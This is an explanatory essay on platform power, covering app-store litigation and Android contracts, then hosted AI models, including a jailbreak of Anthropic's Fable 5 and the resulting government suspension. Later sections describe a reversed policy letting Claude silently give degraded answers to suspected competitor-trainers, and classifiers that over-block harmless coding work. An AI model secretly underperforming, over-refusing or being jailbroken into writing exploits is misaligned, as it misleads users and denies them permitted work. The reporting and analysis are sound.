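Neither figure shows that registration will reduce fraud. Criminal gangs can buy or rent other people's identities, as they already do with bank accounts. In Singapore, police counted about 1,900 phone malware scams in 2023, with losses of at least S$34 million. Google responded there in early 2024 with a narrower measure that blocks sideloaded apps if they request permissions these frauds depend on, such as reading text messages. That measure doesn't require developers to identify themselves, and the restart and the wait would also work without registration. The case for registration depends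 on how much it adds to those defences, and Google has not published an estimate.

Registration also gives Google more control over apps distributed outside its store. Before September, a developer who lost access to the store in a dispute with Google could still offer the app on a website. In the four countries, a developer who cannot or will not register now loses ordinary installation from the website as well, and can reach only users who are willing to go through the advanced flow or connect a cable.

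## When a closed platform gives its owner power

Google's registration scheme lets the company decide which developers can easily reach most Android phones. Owners of closed platforms usually have this power to admit or exclude, along with the power to set prices, write rules, withdraw a service and see what users do.

Apple has all five over the iPhone. It takes a standard 30% of what customers spend on digital goods inside apps. In March 2026 it removed Anything, an app that lets people create other apps by describing them to an AI model, according to MacRumors' *Epic Games Wins Reversal of Stay in App Store Fee Legal Battle* (2026). Apple told a co-founder that Anything broke its guideline 2.5.2, which limits apps' ability to run code that Apple has not reviewed. On 1 April Apple stopped processing payments in Russia, so customers there could buy apps or renew subscriptions only with money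 already in their Apple accounts. Because Apple runs the payment system, it can also see how much people spend in apps that compete with its own.

The owner of a closed platform gains power from seeing what its users do. In 2020 the European Commission accused Amazon, which runs a marketplace and also sells on it, of using independent sellers' private sales figures to plan its own retail business. Amazon disputed this but promised in 2022 not to use the figures that way. Sellers who suspect such misuse can seldom prove it, because only the platform's owner knows who looked at the data.

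A company can have all five powers over a platform that hardly anyone uses. The powers matter more when many people rely on the platform and can't easily go elsewhere.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. It is 10,000 for a single seller and 100 for a hundred equal sellers. Squaring the shares gives larger firms extra weight. If the two smallest of the four firms merged, the index would rise to 3,400, even though no customer had changed supplier. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

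Suppose the four firms make budgeting apps and can sell them only through one app store. The store doubles its commission from 15% to 30%, and each firm loses the same proportion of its sales. Their market shares stay the same, so the HHI for budgeting apps stays at 3,000. The store's owner could also remove any of the four apps at any time. The HHI for app stores is 10,000, but measuring only budgeting apps would not reveal this.

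The HHI therefore depends on how the analyst defines the market. If two phone operating systems split sales evenly, the HHI for phone operating systems is 5,000. If the market is instead the distribution of iPhone apps in the United States, the HHI is 10,000, because Apple runs the only store. Much of the App Store litigation has been about which of these definitions to use.

### From control of access to control of terms

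The usual argument that closed platforms give their owners power has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The owner controls access to the platform.
2. Users and developers cannot leave cheaply.
3. Rivals cannot easily reach those users and developers.
4. Therefore the owner can impose terms that users and developers would refuse if they had a good alternative.

The first premise is plainly true of the iPhone. The Congressional Research Service's *Appeals Court Holds That Apple’s “Walled Garden” Does Not Violate Federal Antitrust* notes that Apple did not deny restricting app distribution to its own store. Apple enforces this restriction with digital signatures. The premise is less true of Android, which allows sideloading.

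The second premise rests partly on network effects, which make a platform more valuable as more people use it. Annabelle Gawer and Michael Cusumano explain in *Industry Platforms and Ecosystem Innovation* that new users enlarge the network and often bring more add-on products. On phones, a large user base attracts developers, and their apps attract more users. Lock-in arises because someone who leaves loses access to that network and its apps, along with the apps and accessories she has paid for and her familiar habits. If switching would involve money and trouble worth $300 to a user, and she expects to keep the next phone for three years, the owner can charge her about $100 a year more than a rival would before she is better off leaving.

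Most people carry one phone, so a developer who wants to reach iPhone owners has to go through Apple, however many other phones are on sale. The economist Mark Armstrong calls this a competitive bottleneck. Apple and Google may compete hard for users but have little reason to compete for developers, because developers need to reach both companies' users.

A well-funded rival may still fail to break in, as the third premise predicts. Microsoft spent years trying to establish Windows phones, but many popular apps were never available on them, and in 2015 it wrote off $7.6 billion, mostly on the phone business it had bought from Nokia. Amazon closed its app store for Android phones in August 2025. Both companies had other problems too, so these cases are consistent with the premise but don't prove it.

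Together, the premises support the limited conclusion that an owner can worsen its terms until leaving becomes the better choice. They also suggest that terms will get worse as a platform grows. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that this happened with today's largest internet companies, which championed openness while they needed it and closed their systems once they dominated. Apple's history fits less well, because its rules were strict from the start and its standard commission has never risen above the original 30%. But the commission hardly fell as the store grew enormous, except for small developers and some subscriptions, and the judge in the Epic case found that Apple had set it without analysing the store's running costs.

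### Reasons to doubt that closure is harmful

Economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that even a monopolist usually gains nothing by taking over the market for add-ons, because it can already collect the full monopoly profit through the price of its main product. For example, a phone maker with no rivals might sell a phone that costs $400 to make. A set of apps costs $50 to make, and buyers will pay up to $700 for the two together. If competing developers sell the apps at cost, the phone maker can charge $650 for the phone and earn $250. If it shuts the developers out and charges $150 for its own apps, buyers will pay only $550 for the phone. It then earns $150 on the phone and $100 on the apps, which is again $250.

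In *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (2003), the economist Joseph Farrell and the lawyer Philip Weiser developed the argument that a platform's owner has reason to welcome good add-ons. If an outside developer makes apps that buyers value at $30 more, the phone maker can raise the price of the phone by $30, so it loses money by keeping that developer out. When an owner excludes an add-on, a regulator should at least consider that the add-on may have been bad for the platform.

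The reasoning has well-known exceptions, and Farrell and Weiser discuss many of them. Several matter for phones and tractors.

- Buyers may not foresee what add-ons will cost. In the example, someone who pays $650 for the phone and only then discovers the $150 apps hands over $800, and the maker earns $350. The Deere plaintiffs made a similar claim about repairs.
- Some users spend far more than others. The judge in the Epic case found that games brought in about 70% of App Store revenue, from fewer than 10% of its customers. A commission charges those people much more than a higher phone price could, and it works only if they can't pay elsewhere.
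- An add-on may make the platform itself easier to replace. The US Justice Department sued Apple in 2024, alleging among other things that it had held back cloud gaming services because they make the choice of phone matter less.
- The owner may simply misjudge its own interest.

These exceptions are common enough that the argument cannot justify every exclusion, but it does put the burden on critics to identify the exception that applies.

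Competition offers another defence of closed systems. In the 2023 appeal ruling on the App Store, quoted in MediaPost's *Apple Mostly Defeats Epic In Battle Over App Store Policies*, Judge Milan Smith reasoned that people who value security and privacy can buy an iPhone and "pay a marginally higher price for apps", while others can choose a more open phone. He argued that forcing Apple to open would leave buyers with less variety. This is a good argument if buyers know what they are choosing. But Apple's rules also forbade developers to tell customers inside an app that the same subscription cost less on the web, and buyers who never saw the difference could not weigh it against the security.

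App review improves security, as the higher rate of unwanted software from outside Google's store suggests, and it also screens out apps that break or mislead users. Checking for malware requires some control over which apps are admitted, but it does not require a 30% commission or a ban on mentioning other prices. On Macs, Apple scans and approves programs that people download from the web rather than its store, a process called notarization. Epic proposed something similar for the iPhone, but the courts were not persuaded that it would protect users as well without Apple's human reviewers, or that Epic had explained how Apple would be paid for its technology.

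### Innovation without permission

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, makes a case for open devices that the Chicago argument doesn't address. In *The Future of the Internet—And How to Stop It* (2008), he calls a technology "generative" if people of all kinds can make it do new things without asking permission. One of his examples is the Apple II. In 1979 two outsiders released VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet, for it, and offices began buying what had been a hobbyist's computer. Apple had not planned this and at first did not understand why sales had jumped.

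The platform owner Farrell and Weiser describe welcomes good add-ons because it can recognize them. Zittrain is concerned with add-ons whose value nobody, including the owner, can recognize beforehand. An approval process is likely to reject some of these or discourage people from starting work on them.

Zittrain also saw that generative machines let in viruses and fraud, and he feared that frightened users would switch to what he called tethered appliances, which the maker can change or turn off remotely. Courts and governments can also make use of this remote control. In 2006 a Texas jury found that the satellite company EchoStar had infringed a TiVo patent, and the judge ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function in most of the recorders already in customers' homes. An appeal suspended the order and the companies later settled, but the order was technically feasible only because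 EchoStar still had remote access to the recorders.

The obvious counterexample is the App Store, which opened a few months after the book appeared. Developers have written millions of apps for the iPhone even though they need Apple's permission. Zittrain would call the iPhone contingently generative, since Apple can withdraw that permission, as it did with the app Anything. Nobody can count the apps that developers never wrote because they expected Apple to refuse them, so it is hard to settle the dispute by looking at the store alone.

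Kevin Boudreau's *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (2010) tracks 21 handheld computing systems from 1990 to 2004, in a market that included personal organizers and early smartphones, and counts the new devices that appeared for each. It separates two things that people often call openness. One is granting access, where a platform's owner lets independent firms build products for it. The other is giving up control, where the owner lets others share in decisions about the platform itself.

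Granting independent hardware makers more access sped up the development of new devices by up to five times, depending on how much access the owner granted and how. Giving up control as well brought a further gain, but it was only about a tenth as large. In an earlier paper, *Does Opening a Platform Stimulate Innovation?*, Boudreau found that innovations involving the whole system did better under tight, integrated control.

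Owners chose when to open their platforms, perhaps because they already expected growth, and a count of devices does not measure their quality. Still, if the pattern holds more widely, an owner can get most of the innovation that openness brings while keeping the power to decide the platform's future. A busy market in add-ons is therefore poor evidence that power has dispersed. The owner also has a financial reason to grant access without giving up control. *Platform Ecosystems* (2017) compares Apple's iOS with Android and describes a trade-off in which the more open system attracts more apps but earns its owner less from the core platform.

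### Apple's store after six years of litigation

In August 2020, Epic Games broke Apple's and Google's rules by adding its own payment option to its game Fortnite on iPhones and Android phones. Both companies removed Fortnite from their stores, and Epic sued them separately.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the Apple case without a jury in 2021. Epic wanted her to treat the distribution of iPhone apps as a market, in which Apple's share would be 100%. She chose the market for mobile game transactions, in which Apple had a little over half, and concluded that Epic had not proved a monopoly. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit found legal mistakes in her market definition but held that they did not change the outcome (*Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc*, 2023). It reasoned that Epic had not shown that iPhone buyers were unaware of the restrictions, and had not identified a substantially less restrictive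 way for Apple to achieve the same security and quality. The American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger enforcement, complained that the ruling makes it hard to prove that one brand is a market.

Epic won one claim, under California's unfair competition law. A September 2021 injunction required Apple to let developers include buttons or links to other ways to pay. It took effect in January 2024, when the Supreme Court declined to hear Apple's first appeal. Apple then allowed links but charged a new commission of 12% to 27% on purchases made through them, and restricted their placement, design and wording (IPWatchdog, *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling*, 2026).

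The table shows what a developer keeps from a $10 sale, assuming that an outside payment company charges 3%.

| How the customer pays | Apple's share | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the app | 30% | $7.00 |
| By link, on Apple's 2024 terms | 27% | $7.00 |
| By link, at the standard rate Apple proposed in 2026 | 15% | $8.20 |
| By link, with no commission | 0% | $9.70 |

Under the 2024 terms, a link saved developers no money and sent their customers through warning screens, so few developers used one. Apple could no longer forbid links, but its control over prices was enough to make them pointless.

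In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt of court. According to Engadget's *Court orders Apple to stop collecting fees*, internal documents showed that Phil Schiller, who ran the App Store, had argued against the new commission and that the finance chief had persuaded Tim Cook to impose it. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Apple "at every turn chose the most anticompetitive option". She banned all commissions on linked purchases and asked prosecutors to consider criminal contempt charges.

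The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but considered a permanent ban on commissions too punitive. Apple may recover only the costs that are "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for handling the links, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. In August 2026 Apple proposed commissions of 15% for standard apps, 10% for certain programmes and subscription renewals, and 5% for small businesses. ETV Bharat's *Epic's App Store Battles Continue As Google Faces New Order* (2026) reports that Epic objected, saying Apple had conceded in its own filing that the necessary costs were zero.

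The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on 11 January 2027. The question in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) is whether a judge may punish a company for violating the "spirit" of an injunction whose text does not mention the conduct. Apple points out that the 2021 order says nothing about commissions. *DOJ Partially Backs Apple In Epic High Court Contempt Case* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the Justice Department told the court the Ninth Circuit was wrong to fault Apple for the 27% charge, but supported other parts of the contempt order. The justices will not rule on whether Apple has a monopoly, but their decision matters to other platform owners. If an order must name every forbidden tactic in advance, an owner that can rewrite its own terms at will has a large advantage over the judge.

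The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to allow rival app stores. Australia's Federal Court found that Apple had misused its market power, and a year later, in October 2026, ordered the company to permit rival stores, direct downloads and other payment services for Australian users from 1 March 2027.

### Google and the open code of Android

Google lost its case against Epic, although Android was more open than Apple's system. A jury decided in December 2023 that Google had an illegal monopoly over the distribution of Android apps, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in July 2025. Apple makes both the iPhone and its operating system, so it could keep other stores off without contracts. Google licenses Android to other manufacturers, and used its market position to discourage them from promoting or pre-installing rival stores. JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit affirms antitrust verdict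 against Google* reports that the judges relied on this difference when they refused to treat Apple's victory over Epic as settling the matter. American law has been harder on a company that opened its platform and then limited that openness than on one that kept its platform closed. A company planning a new platform could reasonably conclude that it is safer to start closed.

Judge James Donato ordered Google in October 2024 to carry rival app stores in Google Play and to let them offer Play's catalogue of apps. Google and Epic settled in November 2025 and asked him to soften the order, but withdrew the request in July 2026 when he seemed unlikely to agree. Under the resulting arrangements, a rival store pays $5,000 a year for access, and Google still collects its service fee on apps people get from Play's catalogue through the rival, according to MacRumors' *Google and Epic Abandon Injunction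 Modification Request* (2026).

The first version shows how much an owner can do with small design choices. Searching Google Play for "store for apps" brought up physical shops such as Walmart. Aptoide, the only rival store available, appeared under a separate banner, with a "View" button where other apps have "Install". Engadget's *Google must make it easier to install alternative app stores, judge orders* reports that Donato called this "anticompetitive friction" and gave Google a week to fix it.

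The European case concerns Google's search engine more than its store, and it shows how a company can control a platform whose code is public. The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over three kinds of contract with phone makers and mobile networks. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) describes them:

- Distribution agreements let a manufacturer have the Play Store only if it also pre-installed Google Search and the Chrome browser.
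- Anti-fragmentation agreements let a manufacturer pre-install Google Search and the Play Store only if it promised not to sell any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved.
- Revenue-sharing agreements paid manufacturers and networks a share of Google's advertising income if they pre-installed no rival search service on an agreed range of devices.

In September 2022 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the part of the decision about revenue sharing but upheld the rest, and set the fine at €4.125 billion. Google replied that Android had "created more choice for everyone, not less". On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal.

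The judges accepted that people tend to stay with the apps already on their phones, and that Google had not shown that they stayed with its search engine only because of its quality. They also held that the Commission does not always have to work out what would have happened without the contracts, or prove that the contracts could shut out a rival as efficient as Google. This makes such cases easier to bring, but it also means the judgment does not establish how much of Google's success in search came from the contracts.

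The anti-fragmentation agreements are the most directly relevant to open source. Manufacturers could still alter Android's code and sell phones running the result, but Google made this very risky, because a manufacturer that sold one unapproved device could lose the Play Store on its entire range. The Commission found that this kept several large manufacturers from making devices with Fire OS, Amazon's version of Android. Google argued that incompatible versions would break apps and harm everyone who relied on Android. That danger is real, but the courts did not accept it as a justification for the agreements.

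Joel West described this kind of strategy in *How open is open enough?* (2003), a study of three established computer companies that adopted some open source software while trying to keep control and stay distinct from competitors. A company using this strategy releases the parts that help its platform spread and keeps the parts that customers cannot do without. For Android, the parts kept are the store and the background services.

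In May 2019, American export restrictions cut the Chinese company Huawei off from Google's proprietary apps. Huawei continued to use Android's public code, but its phone sales outside China collapsed. Later restrictions on chips also contributed to the fall. Huawei eventually built its own operating system and app store, which succeeded mainly in China, where Google's apps had already been largely unavailable for years.

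## What the provider of a hosted AI model can decide, and who can overrule it

When American export restrictions cut Huawei off from Google's apps, the company could still build on Android's public code. A business that rents an AI model has no similar fallback if the provider ends the service, whether by choice or on the orders of a government with authority over it.

### Renting a model compared with holding its weights

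| Decision | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The provider admits, checks and removes customers | Anyone with a copy and enough compute, subject to the licence |
| For what | The provider writes a usage policy and backs it with filters | The holder decides, within the law and the licence |
| At what price | The provider sets the price and the usage limits | The holder pays for chips, electricity and staff |
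| Which version | The provider replaces and retires versions | The holder can keep one version indefinitely |
| What records to keep | The provider decides what to store and for how long | The holder decides, and can run the model offline |
| Changing or studying it | Only as far as the provider allows | The holder can fine-tune it and record its internal activity |
| Training rival models | The large American providers' terms generally forbid it | It depends on the licence |

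Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used most of the powers in the middle column during 2026. In early July, subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on its new model, Claude Fable 5, but after 7 July they had to buy usage credits for it. If a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company also required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so it could study attempts to get round the safeguards. It conceded that this had "real costs" with customers. A hospital that sends referral letters to a hosted model would have to check whether its confidentiality rules allow the provider to keep them.

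Usage rules can block users the provider never meant to stop. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The agency had to wait while Anthropic and its partners arranged more suitable access.

The ban on training rival models caused a sharper argument when Anthropic adopted a policy that let Claude silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training a competing system. Many researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the company's real mistake was to assume the decision was its to make. Secrecy made the policy worse than an ordinary ban, because customers who didn't know their answers had been degraded had no reason to go elsewhere and might publish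 wrong results.

Of the rights in the last column, keeping a version may be the most useful to the hospital. If it has tested a model on a thousand of its own letters, it knows roughly what errors to expect, and it would have to repeat the tests on a replacement. Researchers care more about access to the model's internals. With the weights, they can record the numbers the model computes while it answers, alter some of them and see how the answer changes, whereas an API usually returns little more than the text.

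### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organizations that use it to find and fix flaws in software. Fable 5 was for everyone else. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that appear to aid a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

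Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups helped Anthropic test these safeguards for thousands of hours. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrow jailbreak. They worded their prompts in a way that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report.

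On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

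Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Simon Willison's blog post *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), named after the company's announcement, includes a log from a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59pm, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

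The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It advises businesses to search their systems for software that calls Fable 5 automatically, since an employee could be using the model through a sales or coding tool without knowing it.

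Anthropic then tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also found that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, this jailbreak added almost no risk, and the order withdrew capabilities that remained available elsewhere. Kimi K2.7 belongs to a line of open-weight models, so an order to an American company could not have made it unavailable.

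Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, although it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. Officials could also reply that on 12 June they did not know whether the same trick would unlock more of the model's abilities. Mythos 5, the same underlying model, is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. That uncertainty is a fair argument for a pause of a few days, but a weaker one for the 18-day suspension.

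During that time Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but did not publish how often it happens, so outsiders cannot tell how much ordinary work the classifier disrupts.

The government let Mythos 5 return first. On 26 June it approved access for a set of American organizations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies by the count of Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out what Anthropic had agreed to:

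- detect and address security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In its own, longer list of commitments, Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint testing. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would be based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are correct.

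Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out. Foreigners could use Fable 5 again on 1 July, so the government had evidently stopped insisting that they be kept out.

Power shifted several times in those three weeks. On 9 June Anthropic alone decided how strict the safeguards would be and who would get the version with fewer of them. According to a Politico report that Bove cites, officials then asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. The Commerce Department could override him with a letter, though Anthropic chose how to comply. Because Anthropic did not check users' nationalities, a ban on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown. Only the Commerce Department could end the suspension, so Anthropic had to offer fixes and promises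 until officials were satisfied. Customers could do little except switch to another model.

By the end, the government had negotiated more influence over Anthropic's future models than it had on the day of the launch. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set by statute. It argued that the June order did not meet that standard.

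A government can therefore cut off every user of a hosted model through its provider. Some European lawmakers called this power an American "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. A company in Madrid that had built its customer service on Fable 5 lost the model because of an order from a government it could not vote for or easily sue.

The same arrangement let Anthropic correct a fault after release. The new classifier applied to every conversation with Fable 5 without users having to install anything. If somebody finds a similar fault in Kimi K3, Moonshot can add a filter to its own service but not to the hospital's copy or a criminal's. The Fable 5 case is stronger evidence that a provider can make such a correction than that this one prevented harm, because older models could already do what the new classifier blocks.

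### Choosing who gets the strongest models

Anthropic had been choosing its customers since 7 April 2026, when it announced the first Mythos model. It considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly, so it offered it through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. The first recipients included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. If these companies repair their software before attackers have equally good tools, everyone who uses the software benefits, including people without access to the model.

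Some evidence suggests that the programme worked. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some participants found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. The participants counted these themselves, and Anthropic has not published how many were serious or how many they have fixed. At the consultancy Booz Allen, one analyst used the model to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that had previously taken a larger team several months.

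White House officials opposed Anthropic's proposal to add about 70 organizations, which would have more than doubled the number taking part, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that officials were preparing at the same time to expand the government's own use of Mythos. Anthropic later added more organizations, including some outside the United States.

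In June two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI for similar limits on GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. On 26 June OpenAI offered the model to around 20 companies. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer".

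OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and a June executive order also framed early government access to new models as voluntary. But OpenAI agreed while Fable 5 was still offline, having just seen what could happen to a company that refused. Altman told staff that the limited preview was the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible. OpenAI also said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders.

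In less than three months, the choice of recipients had gone from one company's decision to a joint decision by the companies and the White House. By December, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to US public-sector security teams that passed its verification programme and met further conditions. Verification is better than choosing recipients privately because organizations can apply, but it still favours those with the staff to complete the process.

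Selective access also affects competition. Several of the first Glasswing members sell cloud services or their own AI models, and they could use the strongest security model months before smaller rivals. A small software company outside the programme gets the repairs that Microsoft or Google makes to shared software, but it has to find the flaws in its own code with weaker tools, and attackers will eventually have better ones. How much this matters depends on how long access stays restricted.

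### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic tried to limit the US military's use of Claude through its contract terms. That attempt is the best available test of whether a model's private owner can restrain a state.

The most detailed account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a version called Claude Gov, whose looser terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare,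 and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally applied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential industries, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

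Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred every military contractor from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed in early March. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted the terms.

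Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The rulings point in different directions:

- **27 August, Northern District of California.** Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had denied it a fair hearing. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would. She stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.
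- **25 September, D.C. Circuit.** Two of three appeal judges upheld the Pentagon's decision under a 2018 law that covers manipulation by "any person". They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant. They concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, and that its public views on AI were not the cause.

The judges in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Together, the rulings allow the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its own systems and from work under its contracts, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban. A company that makes aircraft parts for the military can still use Claude in unrelated business, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

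Both courts considered how much control Anthropic has over a model after delivering it. The Pentagon warned in its original memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found this impossible on the undisputed evidence. Claude Gov runs on systems where Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and the two restrictions existed only in the contract. Although the weights were secret, Anthropic had far less power over the Pentagon than over an ordinary subscriber to Fable 5. A provider can cut off or correct a user because it runs the machines, so it loses much of that power when a closed model runs on the customer's systems.

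The appeal judges noted that Anthropic trains each new version to refuse certain tasks, and that the Pentagon could not forever use an old version "trapped in amber" (opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On this reasoning, Anthropic's remaining power was to decide what the next Claude would do. Any buyer of a closed model depends on its maker in the same way. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, objected that the law was about subversion and deceit, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

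On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because since 2018 it has reversed several panels that sided with the executive.

Joel Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology, because commanders then cannot be sure what will work. The Pentagon had some basis for that worry. By its account, Anthropic's leaders suggested in a December 2025 meeting that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the limits, which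 would be a poor arrangement for missile defence.

Thayer's argument is strong against a supplier that can interfere during an operation, but weaker against limits that both sides know about before signing, because the buyer can refuse them and go elsewhere. The Pentagon did go elsewhere, and Anthropic's refusal did little to restrain it because Anthropic had no power over what the military did with a rival's model. Even while Anthropic's restrictions were in force, the company could not check whether anyone was obeying them.

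Anthropic got more leverage from its Mythos model than from its contract. By April the National Security Agency was using Mythos and other agencies were asking for it, while the Pentagon was fighting the company in court. A supplier's refusal evidently matters more when nobody else can offer an equally good model. If the Pentagon could have downloaded a model of similar quality, it could have fine-tuned it to accept any task and run it on its own machines without a supplier's agreement.

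## Whether downloadable models weaken the hold of closed providers

Most businesses ask less of a model than the Pentagon does, and many can already download one that does their work. If enough of them did so, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would lose some of their power over prices and terms, even over customers who stayed, because those customers could credibly threaten to leave. That conclusion depends on three premises:

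- Open-weight models are good enough for what buyers want to do.
- Buyers can switch to them cheaply.
- Many companies compete to host them, so no host can charge much more than its costs.

By late 2026, all three held for a good deal of routine work, but they were much weaker for the hardest tasks and for the largest open-weight models.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by counting the days between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* for models from 2024 to 2026. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, an American open-weight model from Amazon, was 177 days behind.

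The lag depends a good deal on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the research group's running list of findings, gives an average of four months across many tests for early 2026. For cybersecurity the lag in October was six to seven months, and the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. For reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a slightly shorter cybersecurity lag for slightly older models: four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

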